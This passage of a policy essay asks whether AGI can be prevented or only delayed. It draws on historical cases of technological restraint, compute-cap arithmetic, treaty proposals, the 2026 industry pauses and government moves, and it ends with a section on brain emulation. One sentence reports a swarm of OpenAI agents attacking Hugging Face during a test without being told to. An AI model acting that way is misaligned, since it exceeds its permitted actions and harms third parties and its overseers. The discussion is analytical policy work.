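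The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but employed tens of thousands of people on weapons such as anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin did not admit the truth until 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence.

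For most of its first two decades, the treaty therefore failed to stop one of the world's two most powerful countries. It may have done better at making the weapons shameful, because no government now openly claims to have any, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War. But its earlier failure is a discouraging precedent for any agreement whose parties can't check each other's compliance.

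*Nuclear weapons.* Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and countries such as Sweden, South Korea and Brazil gave up their programmes before building any. Maas counts programmes in 31 to 38 countries, including some that governments only considered, so 71% to 76% of those countries have no nuclear weapons today.

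Kennedy was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful", so his numbers suggest what a well-informed person thought was likely if nobody acted. Governments did act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and introduced inspections, and exporters restricted sensitive equipment. The United States pressed its allies to stop pursuing nuclear weapons and promised to defend many of them, which gave them a substitute for bombs of their own.

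The United States built nuclear weapons within about three years of setting up the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Restraint came afterwards and applied to who else got them and whether anyone used them. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

*Mirror bacteria.* Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. All known organisms, for example, build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse form of every such molecule. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and immune systems might largely fail to detect it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

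In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought it was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards it, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her attempt to build a mirror cell. In 2025 researchers held conferences on the problem in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. A mirror ribosome, for example, would be very useful for making mirror proteins, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

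Chemists can already make small mirror molecules, the most promising part for medicine, without any living cell, so researchers give up little by stopping work on mirror life. Their restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Still, the warning came unusually early, and from people who had the skill and the desire to build mirror life themselves.

| Technology | What people stopped | How long | Means | Substitutes | Quick, overwhelming advantage? |
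|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of research | About 7 months, then strict rules for a few years | Scientists' agreement, funders' rules | Few for research; animal insulin for patients | No, large but gradual |
| Human reproductive cloning | Use, but not all related research | Nearly 30 years | Laws, stigma, medical danger | IVF, donated eggs and sperm | No |
| Heritable gene editing | Use, with one known breach | Since 2015 | Laws, professional norms, prison | Embryo screening, for most couples | No |
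| Biological weapons | Open development, but not the secret Soviet programme | Since 1975 | Treaty without inspections | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Disputed |
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to most interested countries, but not invention | Since 1970 | Treaty, inspections, alliances, pressure | Protection by an ally | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Some work towards a living cell | Since December 2024 | Scientists' warning | Mirror molecules made by chemists | No |

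### Does an overwhelming advantage always win?

Barnett and colleagues end up relying on the rule that nobody can prevent a technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage, though they accept that people may delay it or regulate its use. The table is consistent with this, since the one clear case of such a technology is the nuclear bomb, which people built.

One clear case is not much to base a law of history on, however. Suppose you started with no idea how often restraint fails under these conditions, and treated every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seeing *n* cases, all of them failures, you should give the next one this chance of failing:

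$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The formula gives a probability of 2/3 after one failure to hold a technology back, and 3/4 after two. That is a reason for pessimism, but it is far from "inevitable". Reaching 95% would take 18 failures without a single success. The formula also assumes that the cases are alike, and nobody tried very hard to stop the first atomic bomb. The United States built it in secret during a world war, fearing that Germany would get there first. The bomb is evidence that a government will build an overwhelming weapon when it wants to, but much weaker evidence that it would do so despite a determined effort to prevent it.

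The bomb fits the rule that somebody will build the technology, but it is a counterexample to the stronger rule that everyone who can build it will do so. Sweden and South Korea could probably have had nuclear weapons decades ago, but neither has them. A defender of the stronger rule can fairly reply that an American guarantee removed most of the advantage, but that means other countries can sometimes change how large an advantage is.

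Biological weapons are harder to classify. The United States gave them up voluntarily, while the Soviet Union broke a treaty and spent a fortune to develop them. If the weapons offered an overwhelming advantage, the rule is wrong about the American decision. If they didn't, the Soviet Union got very little for what it spent. The two governments had similar scientific knowledge but reached opposite conclusions about what the weapons were worth.

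This makes it doubtful that anyone can apply the rule in advance. In 1942 German officials decided that even the atomic bomb would take too long to affect the war, and kept their project small. Mistakes in the other direction are also common. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aeroplane designed to stay in the air for days or weeks, and cancelled it in 1961. If it had worked, historians might now list it among the weapons that no great power could have refused.

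Barnett and colleagues' rule does exclude some technologies before the outcome is known. Anyone could have worked out in 1997 that human cloning would be slow to bring benefits, since clones grow up no faster than other children, and coal and gas were always obvious alternatives to nuclear power. The rule helps least with technologies whose power experts disagree about, such as AGI.

The rule works better if it is about expectations. People decide what to build based on the advantage they expect, whether or not they are right. So restraint is likely to fail when somebody who can build a technology expects a quick and overwhelming advantage from it, and nobody who disagrees can stop them. A researcher could check this in advance by reading budgets and strategy papers. The rule explains both the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat. It doesn't imply that any technology is inevitable, because expectations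 can change.

### How AGI compares

By that test, AGI would be hard to hold back. Several rich companies and at least two governments expect a great deal from it soon. Of the technologies in the table, only the atomic bomb offered its builder so much so quickly. A company with AGI could sell nearly every kind of cognitive work, whereas a country that cools the planet can't charge everyone who benefits.

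The benefits also begin long before AGI arrives. Maas notes that a technology is easier to give up when the route to it is long, uncertain and yields no profit along the way. A half-finished atomic bomb or mirror bacterium has no use, whereas AI earns money at every step. Maas also thinks restraint is easier when a single institution owns the whole line of work or when the work repels the public, and he considers both conditions weak or absent for AI.

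The small number of companies able to develop advanced AI is more encouraging, at least for now. Thousands of clinics and laboratories have the equipment to edit an embryo, while perhaps ten companies could reach the frontier of AI, which is closer to the situation with nuclear weapons. But matching the success rate of nuclear restraint wouldn't be enough to prevent AGI. About three-quarters of the countries with nuclear programmes have no weapons today. If each of ten AI developers independently had the same 75% chance of stopping, the chance that all ten stopped would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. All ten would have to stop because one developer is enough to build AGI, whereas the world can survive nine nuclear powers. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear power stations are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might threaten everybody.

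AGI development falls between nuclear and biological weapons programmes in how easy it is to detect. A nuclear programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, and testing a bomb causes tremors that instruments can pick up thousands of miles away. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, could pass for a drug company. Developers currently train the most capable AI systems in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine. If people learn to train such systems with much less computing power, AGI development will become harder to detect, and more people will be able to build AGI.

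AGI might be easier to hold back than the atomic bomb if its builders expect it to harm them too. A country can use atomic bombs against others without suffering the same harm, at least until its enemy has them. A mirror bacterium would infect its creator's country along with every other, so a government that understood the danger would have little reason to want one. The incentives would be the same in Grace's "suicide race", though people might still build AGI by mistake.

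The danger from mirror bacteria follows fairly directly from what biologists know about immune systems, and the people who stopped working on the bacteria gave up little. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AGI would be, and the people best placed to stop building it would have to give up some of the most valuable companies in the world. Executives can sincerely say that AGI might be catastrophic and still believe that their own version will be fine. For AGI to become like mirror bacteria in this respect, its builders would have to expect it to harm the builders themselves, which is a much stronger belief than that AI is risky in general.

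### Lovely's case, and the reply

Journalist Garrison Lovely made the case that AGI is not inevitable in the *Guardian* in July 2025, and then at greater length in his book *Obsolete* (2026). He argues that what people call the march of progress is a project that a small group has chosen to pursue and that the public could choose to end.

In *Help me launch Obsolete*, Lovely says that the best reason to think AGI will be built is the unprecedented scale of the resources going into it, and that he had to persuade himself that anyone could stop it. The rapid growth of public concern about AI and the example of the Nuclear Freeze movement convinced him. That movement, in the 1980s, demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. President Reagan, who had begun his term with a large military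 build-up, signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a whole class of missiles. Lovely thinks the movement helped change Reagan's mind.

The nuclear arms race is a good example because nuclear weapons gave a real advantage and the two sides deeply distrusted each other. Even large sums of money had not made the race unstoppable. The cause is harder to establish, since Reagan himself had a horror of nuclear war and, from 1985, his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut spending on arms.

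The Hoover Institution has published a reply that names Lovely and objects to framing the debate as humans against machines. It says that people already use AI widely and will still decide what the technology is for. Both points may be true, but Lovely could accept them, because people could keep using today's AI systems without building AGI.

Barnett and colleagues could give a better answer. Each country in Lovely's 1980s example already had thousands of warheads, so it could give up some of them and remain just as safe from attack. The treaty removed missiles but left both countries with nuclear weapons, which they still have. Stopping AGI means giving up the whole advantage before anyone has it, while suspecting that a rival is still pursuing it. On this view, the freeze movement shows that public pressure can limit a powerful technology, which Barnett and colleagues never denied, but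 there is no recorded case of people permanently forgoing a technology that its likely builders thought would give them an overwhelming advantage.

Lovely is right that this doesn't make AGI inevitable, since there have also been very few attempts. But it does mean that a permanent halt would have to achieve something that no previous case of restraint has clearly achieved. A delay does have a precedent, since biologists achieved one in 1974 with a letter.

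## What not building AGI would take

Delaying AGI changes when somebody builds it, whereas preventing it means that nobody ever does. If governments banned AGI and the ban collapsed after thirty years, people who had wanted time to make AGI safe might call the ban a success, but people who had wanted AGI never to exist would call it a failure.

Suppose every country has agreed not to build AGI, and the agreement has a 1% chance of breaking down in any given year. The chance that it survives a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the yearly chance of breakdown is 0.1%, the chance that it survives a century is about 90%.

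| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agreement with a 1% chance of failing each year would probably last a decade but almost certainly not a millennium. Given enough time, any constant failure rate above zero makes failure practically certain. Prevention therefore needs a rate very close to zero, or one that keeps falling. If the annual rate started at 1% and halved every century, the agreement would have about a 13% chance of lasting forever. If it started at 0.1%, the chance would be about 82%.

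Policing alone probably can't keep the rate falling, because it has to succeed every year and AGI is likely to get easier to build. A change in what people want might do it. People everywhere avoid eating sand without anyone enforcing it, and if they came to see AGI as equally pointless, there would be few attempts to stop. But what people want can change again, and for a taboo to last a thousand years, parents would have to pass it on through about forty generations.

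Grace describes the opposite mistake of treating a temporary delay as worthless. Thirty years is a long time in a field where researchers keep finding new ways to test and control their systems, and many people alive today would live out their lives before the ban collapsed.

### Chips, factories and electricity

Governments could start by controlling hardware, because the most capable AI systems need a lot of it and very few companies can make it. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to develop replacements for all of these suppliers, so this control may weaken.

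The chips then go into data centres that are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type that became common in 2023, need about 150 megawatts with their cooling, enough for a small city. The data centres also need power lines and substations, and satellites can photograph the buildings. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, but gives no source. If these figures are roughly right, the American and Chinese governments could together limit about 90% of that capacity.

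Seeing a data centre is easier than knowing what its chips are doing. According to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), Anthropic called in June 2026 for the option of a joint pause, but thought verifying one would be harder than verifying nuclear arms control because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and have some way to check what they were running.

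### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Regulators can measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by outside estimates. A government could forbid runs above a set limit. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable systems every year.

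Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times the permitted computing power today. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the capability fits under the limit after *t* years:

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

At a threefold yearly gain, that takes about 4.2 years. At sixfold, it takes 2.6.

The best-known estimate of the gain comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. (Two of its authors, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, went on to found Mechanize.) The paper found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so the limit in the example would last between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,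 guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which gives 3.3 years.

These averages may mislead anyone designing a limit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements on small models and could explain only a small part of the total gain. Most of it seemed to come from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer. If so, under a limit that kept every training run small, developers would also miss many of the gains that would otherwise weaken the limit. But nobody knows whether the next important idea will depend on scale too.

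Governments could also restrict the research itself. If that cut the yearly gain to 1.2 times, the limit would last 25 years, and at 1.1 times it would last 48. Nobody has measured how much a restriction would slow research, so these figures only show how strongly the limit's duration depends on it. Large experiments need chips, which inspectors can count, but developing ideas takes far fewer, and a published idea can't be recalled. Grace mentions a partial precedent from the 1940s, when Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to keep nuclear results out of print to avoid helping Germany. A modern version would also have to cover AI systems that do research, or a company could keep improving its methods with very few human researchers.

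Regulators could instead keep lowering the limit. To keep up with a threefold gain, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year, and eventually it would cover machines that ordinary businesses own. It is hard to say how far the limit would have to fall, but judging by the human brain, it could be a long way. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Over thirty years that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4. Evolution gave the brain a head start, and the right software might be extremely hard to find, but no law of physics seems to require a huge data centre for AGI.

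Limiting computing power but not research could also make it more dangerous if someone broke the limit. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years. A developer who then broke the limit could do with one data centre what would once have taken 59,000, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the systems in between. If research were restricted so that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year, methods would be about six times as efficient after ten years.

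### The main proposals

The most widely signed proposal is a short statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

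It's easier to build such a broad coalition when its members don't have to agree on details. The statement has no enforcement plan, and it wouldn't forbid an AGI that was only as capable as people. Its two conditions also make it a proposal to delay superintelligence with no set end date, so someone who hopes to see superintelligence by 2045 could sign it.

Others have tried to work out the details. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft that combines a worldwide limit on compute with a moratorium on dangerous AI development, and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the computation used to train a system at 10²⁷ operations and to run it at 10²⁰ operations a second. He thinks the danger lies in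 combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would make the developers of systems with all three strictly liable for harm. He would let people keep building tools that lack at least one, such as a system that is brilliant at designing drugs but can do nothing else.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, wants something much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside those facilities, would need about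 five years to reach the training limit. People could keep using today's AI systems.

The agreement would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the agreement's most important difference from a plain limit on training, because better methods can quickly erode such a limit. The two training limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and methods that became three times as efficient each year would cover that gap in a little over six years. The ban is also the hardest part to check, since research ideas can be developed with little more than a notebook. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet, and they too intend it to last only until development can go ahead safely.

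Rivals who can't agree might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (now at Meta) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country tries to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by hacking it and, if that fails, perhaps by bombing the data centre. Each country knows this and so doesn't try. In the game between two rivals, the threat removes much of the reward for racing alone.

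Deterrence by sabotage needs no treaty or trust, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already describes how great powers would behave. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before anything has happened, based on spies' guesses about how close a rival is to AGI. A country that guesses wrong could start a war over a training run that would have failed anyway. Sabotage also gets harder as the necessary data centres shrink. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want to stop AI altogether either, and they urge the United States to compete in chips and robots. The threat is meant to deter a bid for dominance, so two countries advancing at the same speed might never trigger it.

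### Who would enforce it?

A limit that lasts for centuries needs someone to enforce it for centuries. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined where this could lead. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb out of glass, metal and a battery.

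Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that almost any weapon will have someone who wants to use it. Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general is unpromising. For the worst cases he considers extremely effective policing and much stronger global government. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck, while software watches for forbidden activity and alerts human officers.

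Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system now. He warns that one strong enough to stop every dangerous inventor could also keep a tyranny in power. But he thinks a world where atomic bombs were easy to make might have no better option.

How far an AGI ban would have to go in this direction depends on how much computing power AGI needs. While it takes thousands of chips, inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings and leave everyone else alone. Suppose AGI would take 10²⁷ operations today. A single H100 can do about 10²² in a year, and at a threefold yearly gain AGI would come within its reach in about ten and a half years. At a gain of 1.2 times, it would take 63 years. After that, a ban would mean watching private computers in nearly every town. (The gains might stop long before then, in which case inspecting data centres would be enough.)

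Whoever enforced a ban on AGI would be better placed than anyone else to build it in secret, since they would control the chips and understand the forbidden research. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that they did so, the ban would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, even if nothing else threatened it. Splitting enforcement between rival powers would help, because they could watch each other, but it would also let any one of them end the agreement.

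Supporters of a ban can reply that AGI might concentrate power even more than the ban would. That is a good reply for a ban of a few decades, which might need little more than chip registers and inspectors. It is less convincing for a permanent ban, which might have to stay in force long after a few inspectors were no longer enough to enforce it.

The benefits people would give up are also a stronger argument against preventing AGI than against delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation. A permanent ban would mean six million more deaths every year, or 600 million over a century, so it would have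 to remove a much larger risk.

### What companies did in 2026

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number later passed 1,200. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). They didn't ask anyone to use those tools yet. The signatories didn't all agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

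Amodei, who had signed, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His main reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, without being told to. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

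In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the companies set the pace, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Some companies did stop work. OpenAI paused testing after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The September pause came at "a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

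In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls this delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may be substantial for a company's market share, but it does very little to delay AGI. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by about 13% in six weeks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued.

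Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the more basic problem that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm either the original date or the new one. The company had at least mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also released new models in September and November while preparing to sell its shares.

All these pauses were temporary, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great and he thinks people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause by everyone, including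 China. That would remove his first reason, and it isn't clear whether he thinks the other two are enough to reject such a pause.

OpenAI's statement, published the same day, comes closest to accepting prevention. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But they also want to keep building smarter AI, with limits that can rise as safety methods improve. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Unlike a limit on computing power, a perplexity limit would still apply if better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with less computing power. But developers can't measure a model's perplexity until they train it, so the limit might catch an AGI only after it existed.

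### What governments did

The American government showed in 2026 that it could delay AI. According to ARY News, the government blocked the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he also says people have to watch it carefully.

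On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI in general). They promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. These promises are voluntary, and none requires a company to slow down. The most useful part may be a promise to meet regularly on safety. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* mentions a lawsuit that accuses four AI companies of such an agreement. If the accord protects the safety meetings from claims like this, it removes one obstacle to a joint delay.

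The United States and China also began to talk. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, the American treasury secretary said that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement included this. A country could keep such a promise and still build AGI. The talks matter more as practice for a coalition like MIRI's, which would need these two governments to trust each other's inspectors.

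Some politicians and campaigners want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In October more than 60 popular online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. If such pressure grew, it could change what governments want, and only that change could make the failure rate keep falling. So far neither superpower has agreed to any limit on how capable an AI system may become.

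Britain is making the next large attempt. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that he needs the support of the United States and China. The summit is due in late November 2027. If efficiency triples each year, the computing power needed for any given capability will have fallen by about two-thirds by then.

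## Brain emulations and Hanson's world of copied minds

If restrictions on AGI fail, or nobody imposes them, people could end up sharing the Earth with an enormous number of software minds. The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of such a world in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). He assumes that the minds would be brain emulations, which he calls ems, and uses mostly ordinary economics and physics to work out what would follow from this one technology.

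Much of Hanson's world follows from the fact that people can copy and save a program but not a brain. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning, but a hospital with a software surgeon would pay for the training once and then make copies. An employer could also save a software bookkeeper on a morning when she was well rested and start every day's work from that saved copy. She would always be fresh, but she would never learn anything from the job.

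A program also runs faster on faster hardware. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours. The same hardware could instead run a thousand copies at normal speed, for the same total amount of thinking. Extra speed is better when each step depends on the last, as in a long proof, while extra copies are better when the work can be divided. Neither would shorten the time a clinical trial has to wait to see how patients respond.

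Editing is the least certain of these powers. Developers routinely retrain AI systems, but nobody knows which of the trillions of connections in a person's brain to change to make her more patient.

### How many minds could the Earth run?

Suppose a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and one kilowatt of power. A one-gigawatt data centre could then run a million of them. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts, and all of it together could run about 3.4 billion minds. Working around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 14 billion people working forty-hour weeks.

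One kilowatt per mind is optimistic for 2023's hardware. An H100 chip draws 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling and performs about a third of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each mind would need three chips and nearly five kilowatts. That cuts the number of minds to about 700 million, though newer chips are more efficient.

The 10¹⁵ is much less certain than the electricity. It comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, who consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the number. He gave most weight to working out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the brain's tasks. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10%. If power rises in proportion to computation, the results are:

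| Operations a second | Power per mind | Minds in a 1 GW data centre | Minds on all the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 watts | 100 million | 340 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 kilowatt | 1 million | 3.4 billion |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 kilowatts | 10,000 | 34 million |
| 10²¹ | 1 gigawatt | 1 | 3,400 |

Within the range Carlsmith finds plausible, software minds could outnumber humans forty to one, or there could be only about as many as there are people in Peru. His numbers also leave out memory and data movement, which often limit real computers before processing speed does.

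### From a brain to a program

Carlsmith asked what it takes to do the brain's work. Copying a particular brain is a different task and may be much harder. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diarist never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't, because it reproduces the brain's internal processes as well as its behaviour.

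The standard plan for making one is by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, who wrote it after a workshop of neuroscientists and computer scientists in Oxford. It has four main steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice through a microscope. The workshop's consensus was that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. This destroys the brain.
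2. Reconstruct. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where one neuron signals to another. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.
3. Model. Researchers choose equations for how neurons and synapses behave, then fill in the numbers, such as how strongly each synapse acts on its neighbour.
4. Run. A computer updates every part of the model thousands of times a second, while other software supplies a body and surroundings.

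Nobody would have to understand how the brain produces intelligence to copy one, just as you can photocopy a book in a language you can't read. But the copy has to include every detail that matters, and Sandberg and Bostrom say it is an open question how much detail that is. If it is enough to model neurons as either firing or silent, they estimate that a human emulation needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Modeling the electrical state of every small section of every neuron raises that to 10²², and including the brain's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵ or more. At a kilowatt for every 10¹⁵ operations a second, the world's electricity could run 3.4 million emulations of the first kind but only 340 of the second.

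Copying a mind like this would also take time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the electrical model would occupy about 10,000 terabytes. Sending that over a single 400-gigabit-per-second link would take more than two days, though a thousand links in parallel would send it in a little over three minutes.

They concluded that if the electrical model is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The forecast was mostly about computers. A computer fast enough to run the electrical model would cost a million dollars in 2033 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, but not until 2068 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers.

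### What people have scanned and run

Researchers have complete connectomes for very small animals. They have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. They now have several for the adult fruit fly. In September 2026 Google Research and the Janelia research campus released a map of more than 166,000 neurons from a male fly, as TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) reports.

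The mapping of mammal brains is far behind. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail, published in 2025, is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up 0.2% of the brain. Software traced the neurons, and people have checked only a small fraction of them. A similar piece of human cortex is less than a millionth of the whole brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

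Costs are falling quickly, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that better ways of enlarging tissue, labelling cells and checking the tracing with AI have made it possible to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost roughly $120 billion, but human neurons are larger and would probably cost more to trace. The essay suggests that today's readers could plausibly live to see a human brain emulation, in the next few decades but not in the next few years.

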